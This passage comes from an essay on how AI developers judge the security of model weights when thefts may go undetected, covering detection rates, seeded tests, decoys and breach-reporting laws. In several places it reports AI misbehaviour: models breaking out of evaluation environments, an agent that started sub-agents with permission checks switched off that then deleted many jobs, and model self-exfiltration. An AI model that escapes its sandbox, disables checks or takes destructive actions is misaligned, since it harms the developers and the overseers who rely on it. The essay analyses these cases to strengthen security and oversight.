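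Commercial incentives can also push developers toward too much security. Security companies profit from fear and produce many of the figures about the threat. Herley has studied the "shoddy methodology behind cybercrime's scary numbers", according to IEEE's *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness* (2017). Publicised breaches add to demand for security, just as televised floods increased insurance sales in towns that had not flooded. A developer that rushes to buy whatever would have stopped a theft from a rival may be guarding against an attack it was never likely to face. If Herley is right, nothing the developer observes later will prove the purchase unnecessary.

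But Herley's argument assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs, and undetected theft breaks that assumption. He notes that without it, nobody could test any claim about outcomes. When a thief copies weights unnoticed, the developer doesn't learn that its defences were insufficient, so it also lacks the evidence that would justify another measure. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should improve through counterexamples, as scientific theories do, but a developer can't learn from a counterexample it hasn't discovered. Developers may still add measures, because security researchers can argue for protection against a theft that has never happened.

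Herley's argument is also about evidence, but budget decisions depend on cost too. A finance department can cancel a $50 million system without proving that it is useless. Password rules are easier to keep in place because the time everyone else spends obeying them doesn't come out of the rule-writers' budget. Users also often ignore long lists of security advice, so a company can have too many rules and still have too little protection.

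### Drug approval as a mirror image

Regulators who approve new medicines also get one-sided feedback, but their most visible mistakes come from too little caution. If a regulator approves a drug that kills people, doctors report the deaths and politicians ask who approved it. Patients also die when a regulator delays a good drug for two years, but they die of the disease they already had, and few of their families know that a treatment existed.

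Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year but has a 5% chance of a hidden fault that would kill 2,000 people before doctors noticed. Approving it now means 100 expected deaths from the fault, while waiting a year for another trial means 1,000 deaths from the disease. If the public would blame the regulator for all the deaths from a fault but only 2% of the deaths from delay, an official who wants to avoid blame will wait, because they expect to be blamed for 100 deaths if they approve the drug and 20 if they delay it.

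American drug law became stricter in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new rules did more harm than good by keeping useful drugs off the market, and other critics have since said that regulators err toward delay. Defenders reply that the rules also keep out drugs that don't work. Patients may not notice the harm from a useless drug either, because someone who gets no better on it can't tell how she would have done on a good one.

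In the late 1980s, people with AIDS protested outside the offices of the US Food and Drug Administration to demand faster access to experimental drugs. The victims of delay had become visible and organised, and the agency created faster routes to approval. It was under other pressures too, but we would expect this change if the bias depended on whose suffering officials could see.

### What decides the direction

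In both cases, people lean toward avoiding losses that they notice and suffer themselves. Noticing or suffering a loss isn't enough alone, because a manager may know that a rule wastes other people's time and not care, and a company may blame its losses from a theft on something else.

To put this into the earlier formula, let a be the share of a measure's cost that the decision-maker both notices and suffers, and b the same share of the harm from theft. She buys the measure if

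a × C < b × (p₀ − p₁) × L

Her decisions depend only on the ratio a/b. She buys a measure when the harm it prevents, divided by its cost, is greater than a/b. If a/b is above 1, she turns down some measures that are worth their price, and if it is below 1, she buys some that aren't. The developer that judged by visible losses is the special case where a = 1 and b = d.

Two hypothetical measures each cost $50 million a year. The useful one prevents $200 million of expected harm, so anyone with a ratio below 4 will buy it. The wasteful one prevents only $20 million, so only someone with a ratio below 0.4 will buy it. The table gives invented shares for three people at the same developer. Multiplying the harm each would feel from a discovered theft by d gives b.

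| | Share of security's cost felt (a) | Share of a discovered theft's harm felt | a/b if d is 10% | a/b if d is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security officer, blamed for breaches | 5% | 50% | 1 | 0.125 |
| Research head, blamed for delays | 80% | 10% | 80 | 10 |
| Chief executive | 60% | 40% | 15 | 1.9 |

The research head rejects both measures whatever the detection rate. When most thefts stay hidden, the security officer correctly adopts the useful measure and rejects the wasteful one, because her low chance of being blamed offsets how little she cares about delays to other people. When most thefts are detected, she adopts both. The chief executive rejects the useful measure if the detection rate is 10% and adopts it if the rate is 80%.

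Hidden theft therefore pushes all three toward less security, but it doesn't by itself determine how much security they choose. A developer could still over-secure if its security officer could veto any project and felt even less of the delay than in the table. She might also fear a discovered breach disproportionately because it could end her career. Predicting the direction of the bias requires knowing who decides as well as d.

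### The research that nobody attempts

The argument's first premise is that people see the burdens of security, but they overlook some that don't appear in the security budget. A researcher who would need three approvals to compare two models may choose a different experiment. A good engineer may take a job at a company with fewer restrictions. Two teams may each spend a month on the same problem because neither is allowed to read the other's notes.

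These losses could be large. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that the extreme separation of information common in secret American government programmes would reduce AI developers' productivity by a prohibitive amount. To protect research ideas at the highest security levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe measures that include limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. They expect protecting weights to conflict less with productivity, because a developer can keep a file in one place but can't confine everything its employees know.

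Developers may not know how much productivity they would lose to stronger security, even when they try to find out. In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that it could move to isolated networks within one or two years. It then built prototype environments and ran workloads in them to measure the lost productivity. By October it planned to run some finished models in isolated environments "in the near future". Anthropic has not published the test results, so we can't tell whether the loss was smaller than it had feared or it became more willing to accept the loss.

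Hidden costs weaken the first premise but don't overturn it, because it requires only that people notice a larger share of what security costs than of what theft costs. Suppose a developer notices only $25 million of the useful measure's $50 million cost. If d is 10%, it also notices only $20 million of the $200 million benefit, so it still rejects the measure. It would have to overlook more than 60% of the cost before it adopted the measure.

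A bias toward too little security is much less certain for thefts that usually come to light. If the developer would notice 80% of thefts by criminals but only half the cost of preventing them, a/b is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63, and the developer will buy some measures that prevent only 63 cents of harm per dollar. The same company could then have too much security against criminals and too little against spies.

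### How well protected developers say they are

Outside estimates put the leading developers around the middle of RAND's scale. In May 2025 Thiergart thought most were finishing SL2 and moving firmly into SL3, with a few advanced ones perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate, since the companies don't publish their levels. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after a series of security lapses at Anthropic in spring 2026, puts the companies' security at roughly SL3, which is not designed to stop state attackers.

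Both authors want stronger protection, and Thiergart co-leads the task force developing SL5. But Anthropic's own account is not much more favorable. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report of that name, explains that the weight protections are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They don't cover sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several software flaws nobody else knows about. The company added that no leading developer currently meets the standard of protecting against those attackers.

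The report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, a rule that two people must approve access to the weights, and a list of the only programs allowed to run. The public version leaves out caveats on six of them and doesn't identify which six, so an outsider can't tell how well the controls work.

Whether SL3 is enough depends on the model. The article *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* considered SL3 appropriate for the models of its time, mainly because criminals might steal the weights and publish them, but it raised concerns about later models. Google DeepMind planned to go only as far as SL4, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research. Anthropic was the only company that said it wanted to protect its weights against states, and the article judged that Anthropic was not on track to do so in time.

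Anthropic has since said that the threat has grown. It wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had concluded by early April that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract "well-resourced attackers". If those attackers include states, Anthropic's published protections do not extend to a threat it already recognises. That gap alone would not show that Anthropic under-secures its models, because closing it might cost more than the harm it would prevent, or be impossible for now.

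Companies' promises don't settle whether the bias runs toward too little security. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that 11 published policies covered weight security, more than the nine that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve developers' policies on risk management in general, found many commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them. A developer that copied its peers' best practice on every point would have scored 54%, three times the median.

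### What changed after visible events

If organisations adjust to the losses they see, they should tighten security after a visible event. OpenAI did this after DeepSeek's release in 2025 and again after the Hugging Face attack in 2026. Both events were highly visible, though neither was a known theft of weights.

Anthropic reacted similarly to the break-ins it found in July 2026. It paused external tests of its unreleased models' hacking skills and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning. It admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It added an automatic monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen, moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation and asked outside testers to check that an environment is sealed before every run. It later added a test whose task has no permitted solution, to see whether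 a model would break the rules.

Anthropic looked for those break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. An earlier accident, described in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, also came to light through the damage it did. An employee whose AI use the company wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a very sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People might not have found out if that agent had copied a file instead.

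By contrast, a failure that did no visible damage went uncorrected for eleven months. From May 2025 until April 2026, filters meant to block dangerous questions about biology were switched off for about 50,000 people who worked for Anthropic's outside vendors. The setting that switched off the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the saved conversations and found no worrying misuse. Although the filters protect against misuse rather than theft, the case shows how long a gap can last when nobody complains about it.

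The timing of Anthropic's largest security effort is harder to fit to the argument. According to Anthropic, the company-wide effort began in early April, and as part of it the company started moving 150 product engineers to security work in spring, before the July incidents. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* makes it sound as if the move was a response to those incidents. Product teams stopped work on most new features, and each had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work. The company cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

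Anthropic based the effort on forecasts. Its models were becoming more attractive to thieves, its own use of AI agents was growing, and it was adding computers faster than it could secure them. An organisation that learned only from its own losses would not have acted on these reasons. But the effort also followed two embarrassments in March. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a badly configured system revealed information about Mythos Preview before Anthropic meant to announce it, and later that month the company accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic doesn't mention either incident among its reasons, but they may have made it easier to persuade people to stop building new features.

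The forecasts were also incomplete. Anthropic says that the spring work overlooked its evaluations, especially those run by other companies, where the July review found the break-ins. Anthropic strengthened the areas it had considered in advance, and corrected this omission after an incident.

There is little public evidence for the other half of the prediction, that security loosens in quiet periods. Anthropic did weaken its policy in February 2026, when no theft was in the news, by dropping a commitment to reduce the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. But that commitment was a promise about the future, and there is no sign that Anthropic removed existing controls on its weights. The drift is supposed to happen through small changes, such as granting an exception or lengthening an access list, which outsiders would be unlikely to hear about.

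### Other reasons for too little security

Even if developers have too little security, one-sided feedback may not be the cause. Anthropic blamed the change to its policy on a "collective action problem", because the overall danger depends on several developers and one company can put itself at a disadvantage by being cautious without making the world much safer. A developer could understand the risk of theft perfectly and still underinvest in security because its rivals were moving faster, or because much of the harm from a theft would fall on people outside the company.

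The technology for the highest security levels may also not be ready, as RAND thought in 2024. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer could serve its models to customers at all under SL5. Unready technology is a good explanation for the lack of SL5, but it doesn't explain well why the company left some employees unmonitored on a sensitive cluster when it already monitored others.

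A developer may also know the risk of theft and accept it. This seems to be true of Anthropic, which has said that its protections don't cover state attackers. A company would be unlikely to announce this if years without a detected theft had reassured it. But those years may still sway the board that sets the budget, regardless of what the company writes in its risk report.

Each explanation predicts a different response to a change in circumstances:

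| Main cause of low security | What should raise security | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided feedback | Finding missed intrusions, in tests or old records | More of the same quiet record |
| Competition | A rule that binds every developer equally | A private report of missed intrusions |
| Harm to others | Liability or public subsidy | Better knowledge of harm to others |
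| Missing technology | A workable new product or method | More money for existing measures |
| Risk accepted knowingly | A change in the size of the risk or the price of reducing it | Confirmation of what the company already believed |

Events in July 2026 came close to testing whether a lack of information holds back security. Within days Anthropic learned that it had missed three break-ins, and within weeks it had changed how it ran its evaluations. The technology for many of the changes already existed, and no new law had made the company pay for harm to others. Lack of information therefore seems to have been a real obstacle, at least for evaluations. The evidence is imperfect, because the incidents also brought bad publicity and questions from Congress. OpenAI was also pausing work that summer, which made it easier for Anthropic to do the same.

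A cleaner test would be how a developer responds when it privately discovers an old intrusion while its rivals and the law stay the same. If it then spends more on security measures it had previously rejected, ignorance was part of the problem. If it had already expected about that many missed intrusions and changes nothing, it was probably accepting the risk knowingly or holding back on security for one of the other reasons.

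It would also help if developers recorded their estimated chance of weight theft each year, along with the reasons for any change. If a developer's estimate fell from 5% to 2% over three years with no detected theft, and without new defences, better tests or new information about attackers, that would be strong evidence that it was reading too much into the lack of detections. If the estimate stayed at 5% while the board kept refusing to spend more, the refusal would more likely be due to competition, the fact that others would bear the harm, or a decision to accept the risk.

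## How to judge security without waiting for a detected theft

A developer that stops relying on its record of no detected thefts needs other ways to estimate d, the chance that it would notice a theft, and p, the chance that a theft happens. It can measure d by staging thefts and estimate p by studying attackers. It can also search for past thefts it may have missed. None of these methods is precise, but they provide information that another year without a detected theft would not.

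### Staging a theft

A *seeded test* is an authorised attack that the evaluator knows about and the defenders don't. CISA's exercise at the federal agency was one, but a single exercise can't give a rate. A developer that wants to estimate d has to repeat the test and plan the whole series in advance:

- The test team copies a dummy file as large as the real weights but filled with random numbers, so a mistake during the test can't leak a model.
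- The evaluator decides beforehand what counts as a detection. For example, the defenders might have 90 days to report that somebody copied the file. An alert that nobody reads doesn't count, and neither does finding the intruder but missing the theft.
- The tests begin on random dates and cover several routes, including an employee's ordinary access, because the alarms may work well on one route and badly on another.
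- Somebody outside the security department keeps the results, so the defenders can't leave out the tests they failed.

If the defenders notice one of ten test thefts, the best estimate of d is 10%. Ten tests are too few for a precise estimate, though, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.3% to 45%. If d were 45%, the defenders would have only a 2.5% chance of noticing at most one of the ten thefts, and if it were 0.3%, they would have only about a 2.5% chance of noticing any.

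The developer can put both ends of the interval into the earlier formula for a quiet year. It starts with a 30% chance that someone stole its weights:

| Thefts noticed in the tests | Estimate of d | 95% interval for d | Chance of theft after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 0.3% to 45% | 19% to 30% |
| 10 of 100 | 10% | 5% to 18% | 26% to 29% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 55% to 99.7% | 0.1% to 16% |

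Even the ten tests in the top row are useful. The developer still doesn't know d well, but it can reject the idea that its alarms catch 80% of thefts, and a year with no detected thefts should reassure it only a little.

A hundred full tests would take a long time, since CISA's exercise took eight months. The developer could test single steps more quickly, such as moving the dummy file out of the building. If a theft takes five steps and the defenders have a 20% chance of noticing each one, they have a 67% chance of noticing at least one (1 − 0.8⁵). This assumes the chances are independent. If the same tired analyst handles all five alerts, the chance of noticing at least one could be much closer to 20%.

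The interval also accounts only for chance in the test results. A state might be harder to notice than the test team, because it can wait a year between steps and use tools that nobody has seen before. Or it might be easier to notice, because it has to explore a network the testers may already know. If a state is half as likely to be noticed as the testers, the top of the interval for d falls to 22%, and a year without a detected theft leaves the chance of theft between 25% and 30%. If a state is twice as likely to be noticed, the top rises to 89%, and the chance of theft is between 4.5% and 30%. Another ninety tests by the same team wouldn't show which is right. A second, more skilled team might help. If the defenders notice that team much less often than the first, they will probably notice a capable state even less often.

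Frequent tests can also change how defenders behave. They may watch more closely when they expect a test, which makes d look better than it is. They may also mistake a real intruder for the test team. To avoid that mistake, they should treat every alarm as real until the evaluator tells them otherwise.

### Searching old records

Seeded tests measure how well the developer would notice a theft, but they can't reveal whether one has already happened. A look-back review can reveal a past theft if the theft left traces and the developer still has them. For example, Anthropic's review of its evaluations found break-ins that were about three months old.

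After a quiet year with d at 10%, the chance that the developer was robbed that year is 27.8%. If the review would find 60% of the thefts that the alarms missed, finding nothing lowers the chance to 13%, a much bigger drop than the quiet year produced. But if the developer keeps its logs for only 90 days, the review covers about a quarter of the year and would find about 15% of the missed thefts. Finding nothing then lowers the chance only to 25%.

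Kutscher therefore recommends keeping logs well beyond 90 days and sending copies of the important ones, including those from network devices, to central storage. He also advises defenders to look for unusual behaviour, such as an unexpected bulk transfer, and not to rely only on fixed indicators of known attacks. The same applies to a look-back review, because reviewers who search only for the tools of known groups will miss a thief who built new ones.

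The developer can measure the 60% instead of guessing it. If the defenders missed some of last year's seeded tests, the evaluator can check whether the reviewers find traces of those tests without being told about them. A review that finds two of nine missed tests would probably miss most real thefts of the same kind.

### Files that nobody should open

A developer can also plant a decoy, such as a file that looks like model weights but that no employee or program has any reason to open. Opening it sets off an alarm. Almost any activity around a decoy is suspicious, which makes it easier than with most alarms to distinguish a thief from the thousands of people doing their jobs.

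False alarms still happen, for example when a backup program reads every file on a server or a curious employee opens the decoy. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an intruder is active in a given month, an active intruder has a 30% chance of opening the decoy that month, and something innocent opens it in 0.5% of months. If the alarm goes off, the chance that an intruder is present rises from 1% to 38%. If it doesn't, the chance falls only from 1% to 0.7%.

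An alarm from a decoy is therefore well worth investigating, but an untouched decoy is very weak evidence that no theft has occurred. A thief who already knows where the real weights are has no reason to open a decoy. Employees who helped set up the decoys will avoid them, so the developer should tell as few people as possible where they are. The developer should also include the decoys in its seeded tests, because otherwise the 30% is only a guess.

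### Evidence about the attackers

An intelligence agency may learn of a theft by reading the messages of the foreign intelligence service that committed it, or by recruiting someone who works there. Its warning doesn't depend on the developer's alarms, so it is especially valuable for thefts that those alarms would miss.

The value of a warning depends on how selective the agency is. If it warns 40% of the developers that have lost their weights and 10% of those that haven't, the estimated probability of theft rises from 30% to 63% after a warning and falls to 22% without one. But an agency that fears blame for staying silent may warn indiscriminately. If it warns 40% of both groups, the estimate stays at 30% whether or not a developer is warned. Even a well-founded warning may be too vague to help the developer decide which defence to strengthen.

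To estimate p before any theft, a developer can look at how often similar attackers have succeeded against similar targets. If researchers could reconstruct 20 operations by a state's hackers against well-defended technology companies, and 12 had succeeded, the estimated success rate would be 60%. A developer that thinks it has a 50% chance of attracting such an operation this year would then put p at 50% × 60%, or 30%. With only 20 operations, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 36% to 81%, which puts p between 18% and 40%. The 50% chance of an attack is even less certain, and if the true chance is 20%, p is only 12%.

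The hardest part is finding a fair set of operations. A list of operations that victims discovered leaves out successful thefts that stayed secret, so it makes attackers look less capable than they are. It may also leave out failed attempts that nobody thought worth recording, which has the opposite effect. The attackers' own records are better because they include both, but outsiders usually see them only after a leak, a trial or several decades. Authorised tests at other companies are a more practical source, provided that the companies share the results of failed attacks as well as successful ones.

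Which targets count as "similar" is also a matter of judgement. A file of several terabytes is harder to remove unnoticed than a few emails, so a developer that used success rates from email theft without adjusting for the difference would overestimate p.

### Estimating what two searches missed

If a developer has two separate ways of finding intrusions, it can use the overlap between them to estimate how many both have missed. Ecologists use this method to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and later count how many marked fish are in a second catch.

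Say that a developer's alarms found 20 intrusions last year, a look-back review found 15, and five were on both lists. The alarms caught five of the review's 15, or a third. If they also caught a third of all intrusions, there were 60 in total (20 ÷ ⅓). The developer knows about 30 of them, so about 30 remain undiscovered. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap:

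total = (found by the alarms × found by the review) / found by both

The estimate is only right if being on one list doesn't change an intrusion's chance of being on the other. But noisy intrusions are more likely to be on both. Suppose a developer has had 40 noisy intrusions and 100 quiet ones, and each method finds half of the noisy ones and a tenth of the quiet ones. Each list then has 30 intrusions, and 11 appear on both. The formula gives about 82 intrusions, but there were 140. It undercounts because the noisy intrusions lead it to overestimate how well both methods find quiet ones. Reviewers cause the same error when they start with the machines where an alarm went off.

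The formula can also overestimate the number of intrusions. If the alarms mostly cover laptops and the review mostly covers servers, few intrusions will appear on both lists even when each method works well in its own area. If each area has 50 intrusions, and each method finds 60% of those in its own area and 10% of those in the other, each list will have 35 intrusions and six will appear on both. The formula then gives about 204 intrusions instead of 100.

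A developer can check for both problems by staging thefts. If the alarms and the review miss the same staged thefts more often than chance would explain, the estimate is probably too low. If they miss the same ones less often than chance would explain, it is probably too high.

The method doesn't work directly for stolen weights, because a developer that has found no thefts by either route would have to divide zero by zero. The developer can instead use the method for intrusions in general, which are more common, and then ask what share of them could have reached the weights.

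The same dependence affects every attempt to combine evidence. The clean review above lowered the chance of theft to 13% because it would have found 60% of the thefts that the alarms missed. But a thief skilled enough to avoid the alarms may also be good at removing traces. If the review would have found only 20% of such thefts, the chance falls only to 24%.

### The incentive not to look

A developer that monitors more closely will usually find more incidents, and may appear less secure as a result. As in the earlier example of new alarms, the losses that managers see can rise while the real harm falls. If the security chief's bonus shrinks as reported incidents rise, buying better monitoring would usually reduce it.

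Finding a theft can also cost the company money. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) cites research in which companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a breach, which would be $2.1 billion for a company worth $100 billion.

Anthropic's look-back review brought it this kind of attention. On 10 August 2026, less than two weeks after it disclosed the break-ins, dozens of members of Congress demanded more information from it and OpenAI. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Representative Casar, who led the group, complained that Anthropic had not disclosed its logs or said how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside the limits set for it. Casar was criticising Anthropic's secrecy rather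 than its decision to look for incidents, but a company that never counts such events has no embarrassing number to withhold. Congress could reduce that advantage by asking companies how many staged incidents they noticed, since a company that doesn't look would do worst on that measure.

Governments have tried to overcome the incentive to hide breaches by making companies report them. Laube and Böhme built a mathematical model of such a law, with two firms and a regulator. Each firm decides how much to spend on security and whether to report the breaches it detects. The regulator decides how often to audit. Reporting costs a firm an amount R, for paperwork and damage to its reputation. If an audit uncovers an unreported breach, the firm pays R plus a fine F. A firm that only wants to save money will report if the chance of an audit is at least

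R / (R + F)

If the fine equals the cost of reporting, the regulator has to audit half of all firms. Laube and Böhme point out that Germany had 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees, so its regulator would need to do over 40,000 audits. Without audits, no fine is large enough to make firms report, because nobody has to pay it.

If the regulator raised the fine to nine times the cost of reporting, it would need to audit only 10% of firms. But auditors can't tell whether a firm hid a breach or never noticed it. An honest firm that missed a breach would, if audited, pay ten times the cost of reporting in total, instead of twice the cost under the lower fine.

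That unfairness has the advantage of giving firms a reason to look for breaches. A firm that hides a breach and a firm that misses one face the same expected penalty, so knowing about a breach can't make a firm worse off. Once audits are common enough, a firm saves money by detecting and reporting its breaches. *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) found in a companion model that firms under such laws might even spend too much on detection and too little on prevention.

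A law that excuses developers who didn't know about a theft gives them a reason not to look for one, because only firms that discover a theft bear the burden of reporting it. Such a law is more lenient toward honest victims, but it also rewards developers for keeping poor logs.

Laube and Böhme also assume that an audit finds every breach, which is far too optimistic for a theft of weights whose traces have disappeared. If audits find only half of breaches, a regulator whose fine equals the cost of reporting has to audit every firm. They also assume that firms themselves detect 80% of breaches, a figure based on the best systems in a 1999 evaluation. Reporting laws do less good when firms detect fewer breaches, because firms have less to report and more of the fines fall on firms that didn't know they had been breached. By this reasoning, reporting laws help least against the thieves who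 are hardest to detect.

### What reporting laws require

Three sets of rules for the most advanced AI models mention the theft of weights. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, and its text is in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York adopted the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The third is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) and which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

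| Rules | Thefts of weights that a developer must report | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Those that result in death or bodily injury | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Those that result in death or bodily injury | The developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours |
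| EU Code of Practice | Serious security breaches involving its model, including the removal of weights | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 5 days |

Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also cover some other disasters, including certain kinds that do more than $1 billion of property damage, so a developer might have to report a theft that led to one. But if a government copies a model and quietly uses it for its own research, neither law would require the developer to report the theft, even if the developer knew every detail.

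New York's legislature originally passed a broader version. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it would have required developers to report a theft of weights that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if no one had been hurt. The final law is closer to California's, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that it kept the much shorter deadline.

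The EU Code doesn't require an injury. But its wording is awkward for ordinary theft, because it refers to breaches that the "involvement" of a model led to. That clearly covers a model that copies its own weights out of the company. It probably also covers a human who steals the file, since the Code writes "(self-)exfiltration" with "self-" in brackets. The EU AI Act's *Recital 115* lists model theft among the dangers that a developer's security should take into account.

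In all three cases, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns something. In New York and the EU, a reasonable belief or suspicion is enough, which makes it harder to delay a report by leaving an investigation unfinished. But a developer that doesn't suspect a theft won't report one. If thieves steal weights 20 times and developers notice 10% of the thefts, full compliance with the broadest possible reporting law would produce two reports. The state laws might produce none, because someone would also have to connect an injury to a stolen copy that the thief is hiding.

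The EU Code goes furthest in requiring developers to look for problems. They must check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and make it easy for users and other companies to report problems. These sources could have revealed the LLaMA leak, but they are unlikely to reveal a copy of a stolen model on a government's isolated network.

The incident-reporting sections of the two state laws do not provide for audits either. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report. If a report cost the developer $5 million in legal work and lost business, then by the formula above New York would have to audit 83% of developers to make reporting worthwhile. Both states keep the reports out of public records, which lowers that cost. Executives may also report a theft because the law requires it, or because they expect an employee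 to reveal it anyway.

The laws can still help developers learn from one another, because both states will publish yearly summaries of the incidents they review, without naming companies. A summary that shows no thefts could mean that there were none, that nobody noticed any, or that thefts happened but nobody got hurt. The summaries would be far more informative if developers also had to report how many seeded tests they had run and how many they had noticed.

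Some duties under the laws don't depend on discovering a theft. Large developers in both states must publish a document that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights. An outsider can judge that description before anything goes wrong, though it may omit the details needed to tell whether the protection works.

### When to cut a security measure

With these sources of evidence, a developer can adopt a rule for its yearly budget. It should cut a security measure only if the measure costs more than the harm it now prevents, and it should estimate that harm from something other than the absence of detected thefts.

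Under the rule, a year with no detected theft still counts as evidence. The developer should lower its estimate of the probability that its weights were stolen that year, by as much as its measured d allows. But the year doesn't show what would have happened without a particular security measure, so it can't prove that the measure worked or that it was useless.

The obvious complaint is that this makes every measure permanent. If no number of quiet years can justify a cut, the developer will keep adding rules and never remove any, much as Herley feared. Whether that happens depends on how often other evidence changes. Take the familiar measure that costs $50 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 3%, when a theft would do $10 billion of harm:

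| What has changed | Yearly cost | Harm prevented per year | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, after three quiet years | $50 million | $200 million | Keep |
| Tests show that it lowers the chance only to 4% | $50 million | $100 million | Keep |
| Newer models have made this one less valuable, so a theft would do $1 billion of harm | $50 million | $20 million | Cut |
| A new control blocks the same thieves, so removing the old measure would raise the chance only from 3% to 3.2% | $50 million | $20 million | Cut |
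| It delays research far more than expected | $250 million | $200 million | Cut or replace |

The developer can cut the measure in three of the five cases without claiming that the threat was imaginary. The third case should be common, because models lose value quickly as better ones appear. A developer that still protects a two-year-old model as strictly as its newest one may be wasting money, and under the rule it would relax that protection.

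The complaint is stronger when somebody suspects that a measure doesn't work. In this example, the measure pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by half a percentage point. If attackers target the developer in one year out of ten and succeed half the time without the measure, it only has to reduce their success rate from 50% to 45%. To tell those two rates apart reliably, the developer would need about 1,500 tests with the measure and 1,500 without it, which is more than any developer could run. So when a theft would do enormous harm, testing can almost never show that a moderately priced measure isn't worth keeping.

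A developer deciding how to spend a limited budget can manage with fewer tests, because it can compare measures with each other instead of comparing each one with nothing. Suppose two measures cost the same. Testers get through in 20 of 40 attempts with neither measure in place, 10 of 40 with the first, and 19 of 40 with the second. After dozens of tests instead of thousands, the developer has a good reason to spend the money on something more like the first measure, even though it hasn't proved that the second is useless.

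Giving every measure a review date also helps. On that date, the person responsible has to estimate again how much time and money the measure takes and what it prevents. Without a review date, a rule that delays every researcher by ten minutes a day can stay in place for years because nobody has a reason to reconsider it.

The rule's weak point is its estimates. A security officer who wants to keep every measure can raise the estimated harm from a theft until they all pass, and a research head who wants to remove a measure can lower it. Someone with less at stake should set the estimate. The EU Code suggests one way to arrange this, which is to have at least one executive who isn't responsible for research or products monitor risk management. That executive would still have to choose between experts who disagree about what a state can do, but the choice would be on record, and the next review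 could start by asking what had changed.
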